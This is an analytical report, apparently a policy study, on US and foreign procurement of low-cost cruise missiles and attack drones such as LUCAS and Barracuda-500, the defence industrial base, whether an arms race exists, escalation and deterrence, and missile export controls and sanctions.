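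A company with only a framework agreement has no guarantee of orders beyond test missiles. If the Army decides after testing that a containerised missile is not useful, it can buy none, and the manufacturer keeps only what it earned from the test missiles. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new framework agreements to acquire 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles* reported in mid-May 2026 that none of that year's munitions frameworks had become final contracts by early April.

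Lockheed Martin's Patriot contract, worth up to $58.6 billion, moved faster. In April the company received $4.7 billion for the first year, and in July it received a seven-year extension (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Both awards were "undefinitized", so work can start before the two sides settle the final terms, including the price. The makers of the containerised missiles have fixed prices but no production contract.

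Temporary budgets add to the newcomers' risk. Smith (2026) reports in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the current stopgap law holds spending at the previous year's level and blocks new defence production. An established programme can continue, at least at its old rate, but a company waiting for its first order cannot get one. The containerised missiles, which the Pentagon plans to start buying in 2027, are probably at greater risk than the Air Force's FAMM missiles, which are already in the 2026 budget.

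Once signed, the FAMM contracts should shift some of this risk back to the government, because they will guarantee a minimum quantity. Sharing the order among several firms gives the Air Force an alternative if one fails or raises its price, but it leaves each firm with a smaller order. If three companies split the 1,000 missiles planned for 2027 equally, each would build about 333, or 7% of the 5,000 a year that Anduril has said it could produce.

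### Can many firms build LUCAS?

Official sources confirm that the Pentagon wants several manufacturers for LUCAS. In the US Army's account of the drone's trials, *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025), Colonel Nicholas Law, who was running the experiments, says it is "designed to go to multiple manufacturers". The article adds that several firms will also make the warhead, but does not mention who owns the design.

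The government very probably owns the design, though SpektreWorks still held the manufacturing contracts in March 2026. Stone and colleagues said that the government owns it, and Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office promoted the project in 2024, said the same in an interview published in *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon* (Altman, 2026). Horowitz remembered the early funding as tens of millions of dollars, which officials had to find because nobody had budgeted for it.

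Horowitz and the Yuma testers both compare the plan to the Liberty ships of the Second World War, simple cargo vessels that 18 American shipyards built to a common design. Horowitz would have many companies build LUCAS at once and then give larger orders to the best. Such a plan takes public money, as the Liberty ships did when the US government paid for most of the new shipyards. A firm building the government's design may lose next year's order to a cheaper rival. Without a large guaranteed purchase, it therefore has less reason to invest in a factory than a firm that owns its design and can expect to profit from the factory for years.

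Orders for LUCAS are not yet large enough to support many builders. At the 2026 pace, Central Command receives roughly 1,500 one-way attack drones a year. If all were LUCAS drones and five companies split the work equally, each would sell about 300 a year, with annual revenue of around $10 million.

A Pentagon competition for much smaller attack drones shows the pressure suppliers can face. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025) describes a plan to cut the number of suppliers from 12 to five over four rounds, while the price falls from $5,000 to $2,300 per drone and the order grows from 30,000 drones to 150,000. Average sales per supplier would rise from $12.5 million to $69 million, but the seven firms dropped along the way would have production lines and no order.

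Instead of having companies share one design, the Pentagon can have them compete with their own. *LUCAS* notes that Griffon Aerospace is offering its own Shahed-like drone, the Arrowhead, and that the Defense Innovation Unit has chosen four companies to develop other long-range one-way drones. Having several designs protects the Pentagon if the LUCAS design has a serious flaw, but it splits the orders further.

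Some reformers want to extend government ownership to more advanced weapons. *Special Forces Advance Tech and Ops*, another article in the same newsletter, quotes a proposal for simplified emergency versions of critical weapons, which car companies and boat builders could learn to make within months. Under the proposal, these versions would not need to replace the Patriot, as long as Lockheed and RTX believed that they could. That threat would work for a plain cruise missile body, but it is less believable for an interceptor that has to hit a ballistic missile, because a simplified version would leave out the difficult parts.

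### Will newcomers displace the established firms?

At the Air Force's target price, 8,000 low-cost missiles a year would bring in more revenue than the planned output of JASSM at its usual price. If both missiles are priced from the 2027 budget request, JASSM would bring in more.

| Weapon | Yearly quantity | Unit cost used | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMM, all manufacturers | 8,000 | $218,000 (target) | $1.7 billion |
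| JASSM | 1,100 | $1.3 million (usual figure) | $1.4 billion |
| FAMM, all manufacturers | 8,000 | $300,000 (2027 request) | $2.4 billion |
| JASSM | 1,100 | $2.4 million (2027 request) | $2.6 billion |
| Tomahawk | 1,000 | $3.8 million (2027 request) | $3.8 billion |

The Air Force's plan implies spending roughly $4 billion on low-cost missiles in 2031, which could make them as large a business as JASSM. But that depends on the Air Force following its plan through to 2031, the last and highest year, and several companies would share the money. If three companies split the purchases equally at the target price, each would receive about $580 million a year. By comparison, Lockheed's Patriot contract averages up to $8.4 billion a year, and the company's total sales exceed $70 billion.

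Displacement would also require orders for the expensive missiles to fall, but they are rising. Established firms have so far received far more money than newcomers from the wars that strengthened the case for cheap weapons. In 2026 the Air Force announced plans to buy up to 11,200 JASSMs and LRASMs over five to seven years, or 1,600 to 2,240 a year, according to Naval News. Raytheon is expanding Tomahawk production, and in October it won a $24.4 billion award for the SM-6, a ship-launched interceptor (Stone, 2026, *US Navy awards RTX's Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns*).

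The newcomers' main advantage is speed. The first of the additional JASSMs and LRASMs will arrive 27 months after the Air Force signs the contract. Anduril promises its first ground-launched missiles in the first half of 2027, about a year after its framework agreement. The low-cost programmes therefore offer Congress more new missiles within two years, provided the missiles pass their tests.

The traditional missile makers have done poorly in the low-cost market. Defense Daily described a cheap Lockheed missile, the Common Multi-Mission Truck, as a possible contender for FAMM, but Lockheed was not among the three companies that signed agreements in July 2026. Missile Matters lists the project as having no confirmed customer.

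Leidos, a large and long-established contractor known mainly for information technology and engineering, has done better, promising as many containerised missiles as Anduril. It began designing its missile in December 2025, starting from its existing AGM-190A, a smaller cruise missile. The Department of War's headline presented the deal as a partnership with "new entrants", although that term does not fit Leidos well.

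An established firm can also enter the market by buying a newer company. The Norwegian missile maker Kongsberg took a majority stake in Zone 5 in December 2025, so one of the three companies that the Department of War called new entrants in July already belonged to an older competitor. More such purchases seem likely. Anduril can survive a bad year because it has raised plenty of money, including $2.5 billion from investors in June 2025 alone. CoAspire and SpektreWorks are much smaller, and a delayed contract could force either of them to look for a buyer.

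Companies such as Anduril will probably win most of the low-cost market and become permanent suppliers. The older firms are unlikely to shrink before about 2030, because they have years of orders for weapons the newcomers do not make. The two groups will compete more directly once the United States has refilled its weapons stocks and has less to spend on both.

### Production abroad and in containers

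Anduril has agreed to develop local versions of the Barracuda with manufacturers in Taiwan, Poland and Germany, according to Missile Matters. In Germany, its partner is Rheinmetall, the country's largest arms maker. In Taiwan, it is working with the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, the state's weapons developer. The institute wants to build the missile from local parts so that production could continue under a blockade.

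Jennings (2026) reports in *Poland to build Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in agreement with Anduril Industries* that the Polish agreement, signed on 6 July 2026, gives the work to WZL-2 in Bydgoszcz. WZL-2 repairs and overhauls military aircraft. If it can start making cruise missiles within a few years, that will be good evidence that the design is as easy to build as Anduril claims.

Local production gives the buying country jobs and a supply that does not depend on Washington's priorities. The Iran war made independent supply more important, because American stocks fell and allies had to compete with US forces for new missiles. However, a Polish factory that relies on American engines or electronics would still have to wait for them in a crisis. Each new assembly line also leaves fewer orders for the others, which makes it harder to reach the volumes that keep the price low.

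European companies are entering the same market. Destinus sells the Ruta, which Ukraine has used extensively, and the Czech firm LPP planned to field its Narwhal in 2026. MBDA, the largest European missile maker, announced in June 2025 that it was developing a one-way attack weapon with a car-industry company and aimed to build up to 1,000 a month. Car suppliers know how to make thousands of identical parts cheaply and have spare capacity as European car production stagnates. They have less experience with explosives and products that must work after years in storage, so MBDA would presumably keep that part of the work.

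MBDA has been more cautious than Anduril about its larger low-cost weapon, Crossbow. Missile Matters wrote that production could start by mid-2026 if a customer emerged. Waiting for a customer protects MBDA from building a factory that nobody needs, but a government that wants missiles quickly may choose a company that already has a factory.

The most unusual plan would move production to the troops. Altman reports that Machina, a Californian robotics company, has a $9 million LUCAS contract to test production with equipment packed in containers. Its robots shape sheet metal without the special tooling that a conventional factory needs for each product. Machina told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that a factory making JASSM fuel tanks could switch to drone airframes, so the company could supply makers of both conventional cruise missiles and low-cost drones.

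Machina's contract is small, and it is somewhat unclear what it will prove. *Machina to develop airframe for US Military's LUCAS-class drones* (Singsit, 2026) describes the task as developing and qualifying a metal airframe for a new LUCAS-class drone. If the airframe is new, success will show that Machina can make a similar drone, but not that a second company can build the SpektreWorks design from the government's drawings.

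A portable factory would reduce the need to ship bulky airframes across an ocean, and several small workshops would be harder for an enemy to destroy than one large plant. But the robots make only the metal structure. The engines, electronics and warheads, which are the parts most likely to run short, would still have to come from elsewhere. Portable factories make most sense for repairs, or for adapting a drone to local needs. Machina seems to expect most of its business to come from ordinary factories, as it is planning one of up to 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres), more than twice the size of its two existing sites.

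### What happens when orders fall

Demand for weapons tends to fall sharply after a war or a period of tension. After the Cold War, lower spending led American defence companies to merge, and the number of major aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. The companies now building missile factories are betting that demand will stay high long enough for them to recover their investment.

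Manufacturers of low-cost cruise missiles could soon run out of European orders. Missile Matters estimates that European NATO members might need about 20,000 of these missiles in peacetime, worth $3 billion to $6 billion. At its announced capacity of 5,000 a year, Anduril alone could supply them all in four years. If five manufacturers divided the orders equally, each would sell 4,000 missiles and then depend on replacements and exports.

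The faster the missiles age, the more replacements manufacturers sell and the more taxpayers pay. Suppose the US Air Force buys the 28,000 missiles in its five-year plan and then only maintains that stock. If each missile lasts ten years, it would need 2,800 new ones a year, and factories built for 8,000 would run at about a third of capacity. If each lasts five years, it would need 5,600, which would keep most of the workers employed. At the plan's average price of $454,000, replacements would cost $1.3 billion a year if the missiles last ten years and $2.5 billion if they last five.

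Some of that ageing is physical, as batteries and seals deteriorate, and the rest happens because enemy countermeasures improve. Given how often Russia has had to change the Geran's antennas, a missile stored for five years could have an outdated receiver by the time it is first used. Replacing a part is cheaper than replacing the missile. If a new receiver cost an illustrative $15,000 including labour, refitting all 28,000 missiles would cost $420 million. A government that lacks the rights to a missile's design usually has to buy the upgrade from the original manufacturer and has little power to bargain over the price.

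A government can limit the waste by buying fewer missiles each year and paying companies to keep spare capacity. The FAMM contracts move towards this approach by splitting orders, with the stated purpose of having several production lines ready to expand. Idle capacity is unpopular in budget debates because it produces nothing visible. But in a long war, though not a short one, a stock of 10,000 missiles and a factory that can quickly build more may be more useful than 28,000 ageing missiles.

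### Manufacturers and the public argument

Companies that sell these weapons also make much of the case for buying them. In its manifesto *Rebooting the Arsenal*, Anduril argues for remaking American arms production. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, cites the manifesto in a profile that compares Anduril to SpaceX and Tesla and calls the existing defence industry "failing". Anduril is also the source of many of the public figures for the Barracuda-500, including its range and 30-hour assembly time.

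Company announcements can make a sale look more certain than it is. Anduril's statement, carried by ASDNews (2026), said its May agreement "covers the procurement and delivery" of at least 3,000 missiles. Free Press then told readers in Ohio that the federal government had "just ordered" 3,000. Military Embedded Systems' *Air-launched Barracuda-500 munitions to be produced for U.S. military* was more careful, saying Anduril's July agreement "could lead to" thousands of missiles a year. If people believe the government has already promised to buy the missiles, it is politically harder for Congress to refuse the money.

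The older firms campaign too, often by pointing to jobs. When Lockheed announced the Patriot contract, it said that employment in Camden, Arkansas, would grow from 1,200 to about 1,850. Members of Congress care about such jobs, and new factories in Ohio and Mississippi give Anduril the same kind of influence.

Independent researchers disagree about how much to spend. *Rebuilding Munitions Stockpiles Shouldn't Break the Bank*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argues that Congress should not use empty stockpiles as an excuse for a soaring defence budget. *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the large 2027 request necessary but insufficient. CNAS has received donations from large defence contractors, which is a reason to check its assumptions but not proof that its conclusion is wrong.

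The newsletter article *LUCAS* says the Iran war settled whether the drone's rapid development works, and proposes spending $5 billion to $10 billion on 150,000 drones of that size. Without hit rates from Central Command, Congress would have to rely largely on claims from people who make, bought or promoted the drone when deciding on that purchase. The Pentagon could resolve some of the uncertainty by publishing more of its results.

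## Whether states are in an arms race

Officials usually justify buying cheap strike weapons by pointing to a rival's arsenal. American officials, for example, cite China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Journalists often call the result an arms race, but an arms race requires more than several countries buying similar weapons at the same time.

### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is an unusually rapid military build-up by rivals, each responding to the other. In a 1979 study, the political scientist Michael Wallace looked for abnormal growth in two states' military spending that came from their rivalry rather than from domestic causes. In 1983, Paul Diehl counted a mutual build-up when both sides' spending grew by an average of at least 8% a year over three years. Two states can arm quickly against different enemies, so it also matters whether each side intends its weapons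 for use against the other's forces.

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War meets all these tests. In 1909 Britain planned to start four battleships but ordered eight because it feared that Germany was building faster than it admitted. The two fleets were preparing mainly to fight each other.

Ordinary modernisation fails the second test, because a state replaces old or used equipment whatever its rivals are doing. When the United States buys Tomahawks to replace those it fired at Iran, the order may be huge, but it would need much of that order even if China built nothing.

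One possible cause of an arms race is a security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and all of them end up less secure. Dasdan traces the idea to John Herz and Robert Jervis. If each state gains by arming no matter what its rivals do, only an enforceable agreement can stop them. Jervis also described a milder version, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the others to do the same, so reassurance can work.

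Taiwan's planned version of the Barracuda-500 illustrates the dilemma. Taiwan could use the missile against an invasion fleet, but its claimed range of over 930 km would also let it hit Shanghai, about 700 km from Taipei. Chinese planners cannot tell from the missile alone which use Taiwan intends. A short-range interceptor drone causes much less alarm because it cannot reach the other country.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, objects to the phrase "AI arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship, and that military spending on it was too low to count as an arms race. He cited an estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. He still worried that fear of falling behind would push armed forces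 to field unsafe systems.

American spending has since grown greatly. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in 2027, or 3.6% of its total request. But that money would also pay for airframes, engines and warheads, whereas the 2020 figure covered only AI research. Scharre's objection to the phrase "AI arms race" is therefore still reasonable, because states could be racing to build cheap strike weapons, many of which contain very little AI, without racing to build better AI.

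### How the Shahed design spread

The Shahed-136 design has passed from Iran to Russia and the United States, and China now has a similar weapon. In late 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco publicised the Feilong-300D, a one-way attack drone with a triangular wing like the Shahed's. Press reports put its price at around $10,000, but no published contract supports that figure. It is unclear how many the Chinese armed forces have bought, if any. Norinco may be hoping mainly for export orders.

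Copying shows that a design is useful and easy to build, but does not by itself show that the states copying it are racing each other. Russia bought the Shahed from a friendly state because it needed more long-range weapons against Ukraine. If China builds Feilongs for export, it is responding to demand from foreign buyers.

LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, comes closer to an arms race because the United States fired it at Iran. But Iran had been building Shaheds for years before LUCAS existed, and there is no public evidence that the small American stock changed how many Iran builds.

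In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that smaller wars speed up military AI competition between great powers by showing what works and spreading it. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. The Shahed supports the first part of their argument, since the United States reportedly copied one that Ukrainian forces had recovered. It is harder to say how much smaller wars speed up the competition, and Kempkey and colleagues stress that their probability ratings express confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size.

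### From Replicator to $54.6 billion

American spending on cheap autonomous weapons grew rapidly with Replicator, an initiative that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced in August 2023. It was supposed to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. Hicks said they would help overcome China's "advantage in mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Another aim was to make an enemy spend far more to stop each drone than the drone cost.

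*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an account by two of the officials who ran Replicator, puts the program's cost at about $1 billion over two years. The results fell short, at least at first. The Congressional Research Service cites a former official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. Hicks and Sherman quote a similar statement, which adds that thousands more were on contract. The work then passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), for which the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion.

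| Step | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, 2024–2025 | About $1 billion | Planned cost over two years |
| 2025 reconciliation act | $4–8 billion | Hicks and Sherman's estimate for Replicator-type weapons |
| DAWG, 2026 | $225.9 million | Budget |
| DAWG, 2027 | $54.6 billion | Request |
| DAWG, 2027, House bill | $1 billion | Committee proposal |
| DAWG, 2027, Senate bill | $3 billion extra | Committee proposal |

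The request is about 240 times DAWG's 2026 budget, but this exaggerates the growth because other offices were already buying similar weapons. The request is seven to 14 times the $4 billion to $8 billion in the 2025 act, which would still be an extraordinary increase if Congress funded it.

Congress does not appear to have approved any of the $54.6 billion by early December 2026. All but $1 billion of it was part of a $350 billion request for reconciliation money. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reports that none of the three committee bills published by August addressed that request. Several Republicans thought it had too little support, and their party was working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions. *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026) shows that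 the Pentagon was still operating under a stopgap funding law in mid-November.

The House and Senate appropriations committees have proposed much less for DAWG than the Pentagon requested. The House committee would provide $1 billion. The Senate committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion, which would bring the total to $4 billion if it is added to the $1 billion in the base request. A total of $4 billion would be about 7% of the Pentagon's request, but still about 18 times DAWG's 2026 budget.

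Congress's plans for missiles also favour established weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposes $40.6 billion for multiyear purchases of nine established munitions, such as Patriot interceptors and Tomahawks, and $1.9 billion for newer ones, including the Air Force's low-cost cruise missiles, the containerised missiles and Blackbeard. This looks more like refilling depleted stocks than racing to build cheap weapons, although the size of those stocks also reflects fear of a war with China.

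Spending labelled "autonomous" or "drone" can also include expensive equipment. *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes a plan for up to 2,000 uncrewed combat jets at an estimated $25 million to $30 million each. One jet would cost as much as 80 to 100 low-cost cruise missiles at the price in the 2027 request.

The evidence from total defence budgets is mixed on the growth test. The Office of Management and Budget describes the $1.5 trillion request as a 44% increase, but by McDougal's figures the committee bills would raise the budget by about 9%. That exceeds Diehl's 8% threshold, but for one year rather than three. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that even this record budget would be 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average. China's official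 defence budget grew by 7.2% in each year from 2023 to 2025, slightly below Diehl's threshold, though it probably leaves out some military spending.

Approved money also takes time to become weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that, almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation act, the Pentagon had committed only half of the act's defence money. A rival that based its response on the announced sum would be counting weapons that did not yet exist.

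### What is known about Chinese production

Hicks and Sherman recount that Chinese state television broadcast a segment on the American Replicator programme within days of its launch, featuring a hologram of Hicks, and a half-hour special a year later. Chinese public commentary also dismissed the plan as "a fantasy". This shows that Beijing noticed the programme, but not that it ordered more weapons in response.

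The best documented evidence of Chinese manufacturing concerns the Chinese engines used in Russia's Garpiya drone. The orders and deliveries that Reuters reported for the Garpiya suggest that Chinese suppliers can make thousands of engines of this class, but they do not show how many complete drones China has built for its own forces.

Other evidence is weaker. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, which gives China plenty of engineers and electronics factories. But a company that makes camera drones would need different engines and airframes to build a weapon that flies 1,000 km, as well as a supplier of warheads. News reports in early 2025 said that China had ordered nearly a million one-way drones for delivery by 2026, but no contract or delivery record has confirmed this. If the order exists, most of the drones are probably small and short-range.

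The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's armed forces estimated that they had about 400 ground-launched cruise missiles. Its missile tables did not include one-way attack drones. China could have thousands of these drones or very few. It could probably expand production quickly, because it controls more of the supply chain than the United States does.

| Rivals | Unusually fast growth on both sides | Each responding to the other | Intended for use against each other's forces |
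|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Yes | Yes, often within months | Yes, and against cities and industry |
| United States and Iran | American growth from a very small stock; Iranian trend unclear | The United States copied Iran, with no sign of the reverse | Yes |
| United States and China | Fast American growth from a small base; Chinese trend unknown | American officials cite China; Beijing's visible response is mostly commentary | Yes for American plans; likely for China's |

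Russia and Ukraine meet every criterion, but they are already at war, and scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for peacetime build-ups. American plans are clearly aimed at Chinese forces. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. But for cheap long-range weapons, the public evidence shows that the United States is building up in response to China's overall strength, but not how China has responded. An arms race may be starting, but nobody outside the two governments can yet show that one is under way.

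Domestic causes also explain part of the American growth. Hicks and Sherman say Replicator was "never just about buying drones", because its designers also wanted to fix a purchasing system that let good prototypes fail to reach production. Manufacturers and members of Congress with factories in their states also want the orders. Under Wallace's definition, growth from these causes does not count towards an arms race.

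### What states are competing over

The scarcest resources for building low-cost cruise missiles are usually suitable factories and small jet engines, which better software cannot replace. China is well placed on both, while the United States has more money and more experience building advanced missiles.

Guidance software is easier to obtain. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy wrongly treats the computing power used to train large language models as the main measure of military danger. They report that Ukraine uses models with millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on small Nvidia computers roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip.

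The difference in training computation is larger still. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training a small recognition model on 100,000 pictures, with 300 passes through the set and 30 billion operations per picture on each pass, would take 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, around a hundred-millionth of the threshold. These numbers are illustrative, but even a model that needed a thousand times as many operations would be far below the threshold.

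Pictures of the right targets may be harder to get than computing power. Gupta and Reddie cite Zhousidun, a Chinese-made collection of images for training software to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. It shows that someone in China wanted software to recognise these parts, but not that a working weapon uses the collection. Ukraine's collection, gathered in combat, is much larger but contains few warships.

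The largest AI models matter less directly. In an interview with Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, divides military AI into insight (such as finding tanks in satellite images), autonomy and decision support. Small models can handle much of the autonomy, but large ones are more useful for insight and decision support because those tasks involve combining many kinds of information. A state with better large models might therefore find more targets for its cheap missiles, and write and test their software faster.

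In the same interview, Horowitz doubts that a lead in AI research automatically becomes a military lead. He fears that American companies could make the breakthroughs while the government is slow to adopt them, and that China could make them later but put them to use sooner. Replicator's delays suggest that this fear is reasonable. An army that can quickly put useful software into service gains more than one whose better software is still in a laboratory. In Joshi's Ukrainian example, first-person-view pilots needed only about 30 minutes of training when software guided the last part of the flight.

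Factories and parts currently matter most for cheap long-range strikes, followed by combat data. The largest AI models may become more important as armed forces use them to find targets and plan attacks.

### The case that cheap weapons make war likelier

Wallace found that 23 of 28 serious disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with three of 71 that did not follow one. Diehl counted the cases differently and found that only about a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war. Even a strong link would not prove that the weapons caused the wars, because states that expect to fight have good reason to arm. The case against cheap weapons therefore depends on how they might change a government's choices.

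One argument is that low-cost autonomous drones make it easier for governments to start a fight. A government can attack without risking a pilot or spending much money, and it may be able to deny responsibility. The 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities supports this argument, because neither Washington nor Riyadh openly bombed Iran in return.

Other attacks with cheap drones did bring retaliation. In January 2024 a one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In July 2024 a Houthi drone killed one person in Tel Aviv, and Israel bombed the Yemeni port of Hodeidah the next day. None of these episodes led immediately to a full-scale war between states.

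Cheap drones can raise the overall risk of a larger war by making attacks more frequent, even if each attack is less likely to escalate. Suppose, for illustration, that a state makes two limited attacks a year with expensive weapons, and each has a 10% chance of leading to a larger war. The yearly risk is then 19%. If cheap drones lead the state to make ten attacks a year, each with a 3% chance of escalating, the risk rises to 26%. A smaller increase in the number of attacks could leave the risk lower than before.

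Kempkey and colleagues reason similarly about great-power war. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join on opposing sides, that the fighting then escalates, and that efforts to calm it fail. Cheap weapons could raise the rate of smaller wars by making them easier to start. They could also lower the chance of escalation, because losing a drone is less provocative than losing an aircraft with its crew.

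States may also feel pressure to strike first if each fears that the other will destroy its launchers. This pressure depends mostly on whether the launchers can survive an attack. At 16 missiles per container, 600 missiles fill 38 containers. If a surprise attack destroys 13 of them, the owner still has about 400 missiles and can wait to fire. If the same missiles depend on aircraft at two airfields, the owner could lose the use of nearly all of them in one attack. Cheap, dispersed weapons should therefore reduce the pressure on their owner to strike first.

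These drones are also poorly suited to surprise attacks when launched from home territory. A Shahed on a long flight may give the other side hours to move its launchers or fire. Even a Barracuda-500 is far slower than a ballistic missile, which covers 900 km in roughly ten minutes.

Hidden drones are the important exception. Israel opened its June 2025 war with Iran partly with drones its agents had smuggled into the country, which attacked air defences and missile launchers at close range. Ukraine had attacked Russian bombers in much the same way earlier that month. A government that fears such an attack might launch sooner in a crisis, or disperse its forces in a way the other side mistakes for preparation to attack. The premise is therefore stronger for smuggled short-range drones than for Shaheds or low-cost cruise missiles.

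Some writers also fear that a state would attack a rival to stop it from building a very powerful AI first. Horowitz told Schneider that this would require a clear finish line for AI progress, no benefit from coming second, and enough openness for the attacker to know what to strike and when. He doubts all three conditions. None of them applies to cheap strike weapons, which spread between states within a few years.

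### Spread to armed groups

These weapons have already spread to armed groups. Iran gave the Houthis drones, parts and training over many years, and a Houthi drone flew roughly 2,000 km or more to hit Tel Aviv. Before such weapons existed, a movement that controlled part of one of the poorest Arab countries could not have hit a city that far away.

Few groups have the Houthis' territory, workshops, coastline and state supplier. A small cell with none of these would find it hard to assemble, store and launch a 200 kg aircraft, but could obtain a first-person-view drone far more easily. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and to 260 in the first half of 2023. Those attacks involved small drones, and the knowledge that has passed from war zones so far is human skill rather than AI.

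An armed group's drone attacks risk a wider war mainly because the group has a state sponsor. If Israel or the United States holds Iran responsible for a Houthi drone attack, the attack can lead to fighting with Iran even if Tehran did not order it. A sponsor has some reason to restrain the group, but its control weakens once the group can build the weapons itself.

### The case that cheap weapons help weaker states deter attack

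A weaker state can try to deter an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker's economy or to defeat its forces. Cheap weapons make both threats more affordable. For deterrence to work, enough weapons must survive the opening attack, the damage must outweigh what the attacker hopes to gain, and the attacker must believe this beforehand.

Iran is the hardest case for the theory. It had a large and well-known arsenal of drones and missiles, and the United States and Israel had seen what Shaheds could do in Ukraine. Israel still attacked in June 2025, and both countries attacked in February 2026. Enough of Iran's weapons survived for it to keep firing for weeks, so the arsenal's vulnerability does not explain why it failed to deter them. The attackers either expected to limit the damage or thought their aims were worth it. The arsenal did not prevent the war, though it may have influenced later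 decisions, such as the American pause in July 2026.

The war in Ukraine provides little evidence about whether long-range drones deter invasion, because Ukraine built most of its drones after Russia had invaded. The drones have made the war more damaging for Russia but have not stopped it. A threat that fails to end a war could still have helped prevent it, because a government finds it politically harder to back down once it has sent its army.

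Taiwan has a better chance, because an invader would have to cross at least 130 km of water in ships that are hard to hide. $1 billion buys about 3,300 low-cost cruise missiles at $300,000 each. If we assume, for illustration, that 20% get through and that it takes five hits to stop a ship, they would stop about 130 ships, roughly twice the number of large landing ships in China's navy. Taiwan would also need to find the ships while under attack, and China could add civilian ferries to its fleet and use decoys to draw the missiles away. The missiles would help much less against a blockade from several hundred kilometres away, or against bombardment.

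Deterrence should therefore work best for a state that only needs to stop ships or troops from reaching it, and worst for a state like Iran, whose opponents can bomb it without sending in an army. The argument that cheap weapons encourage limited attacks has better support than the argument that they cause surprise attacks between major powers. The same drones that make an invasion of Taiwan less attractive can also make small attacks in the Middle East more common. If growing investment eventually favours air defence, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggest it may, small attacks should become less tempting too.

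### What missile controls can reach

The main international agreement on missile exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement that seven countries set up in 1987 and 35 now belong to. Under its strictest rules, members should normally refuse to export weapons that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Weapons with the same range but a smaller payload fall into a second category, where each government decides case by case.

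Most cheap strike weapons belong in the second category. A Shahed-136 can fly much farther than 300 km, but the whole aircraft weighs only about 200 kg, so it cannot carry a 500 kg payload. LUCAS and the Barracuda-500 also fall below the payload limit, while Ukraine's much larger Flamingo is well above it. The limit was set out of concern about missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead.

The United States has loosened its reading of the rules for drones. In 2020 the first Trump administration stopped applying the presumption of refusal to large drones with a top speed below 800 km/h. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of advanced military drones much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. This makes it easier to sell large reusable drones such as the MQ-9, but changes little for LUCAS or the Barracuda-500, because the strict category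 never covered weapons that small. The looser US reading may still encourage other exporters to interpret the rules generously for their own products.

A bigger gap is that Iran and China do not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), although China says it follows similar rules. Russia does belong, but the MTCR cannot force members to comply. Even binding rules have failed when the customer was a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Until October 2023, a UN resolution required Iran to get the council's approval before exporting drones with a range of 300 km or more. The United States, Britain and France said that Iran's 2022 deliveries to Russia violated the resolution. Russia denied this and could have vetoed any punishment.

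Navies can sometimes stop deliveries to armed groups. In July 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis intercepted more than 750 tons of Iranian weapons, including hundreds of drone engines, according to US Central Command. Such seizures cause shortages, but the group keeps the knowledge it has already gained.

### Sanctions on parts and limits on chips

Sanctions on ordinary electronics are the least likely to stop production, because distributors sell the same parts to thousands of civilian customers. Engines are a better target, since fewer companies make them and each drone needs one. In October 2024, the United States imposed sanctions on Xiamen Limbach, the Chinese company that made engines for Russia's Garpiya drone.

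The sanctions did not cut off the supply of engines, though they may have raised the price or caused delays. Reuters reported in 2025 that the engines continued to reach Russia through other companies, which described them in shipping documents as "industrial refrigeration units". The planned number of Garpiyas tripled from 2024 to 2025. China has controlled exports of some drone engines since September 2023, so it has the legal means to stop the trade. Putting pressure on Beijing would probably achieve more than sanctioning more small companies, particularly for jet engines, which Russia would find harder to replace.

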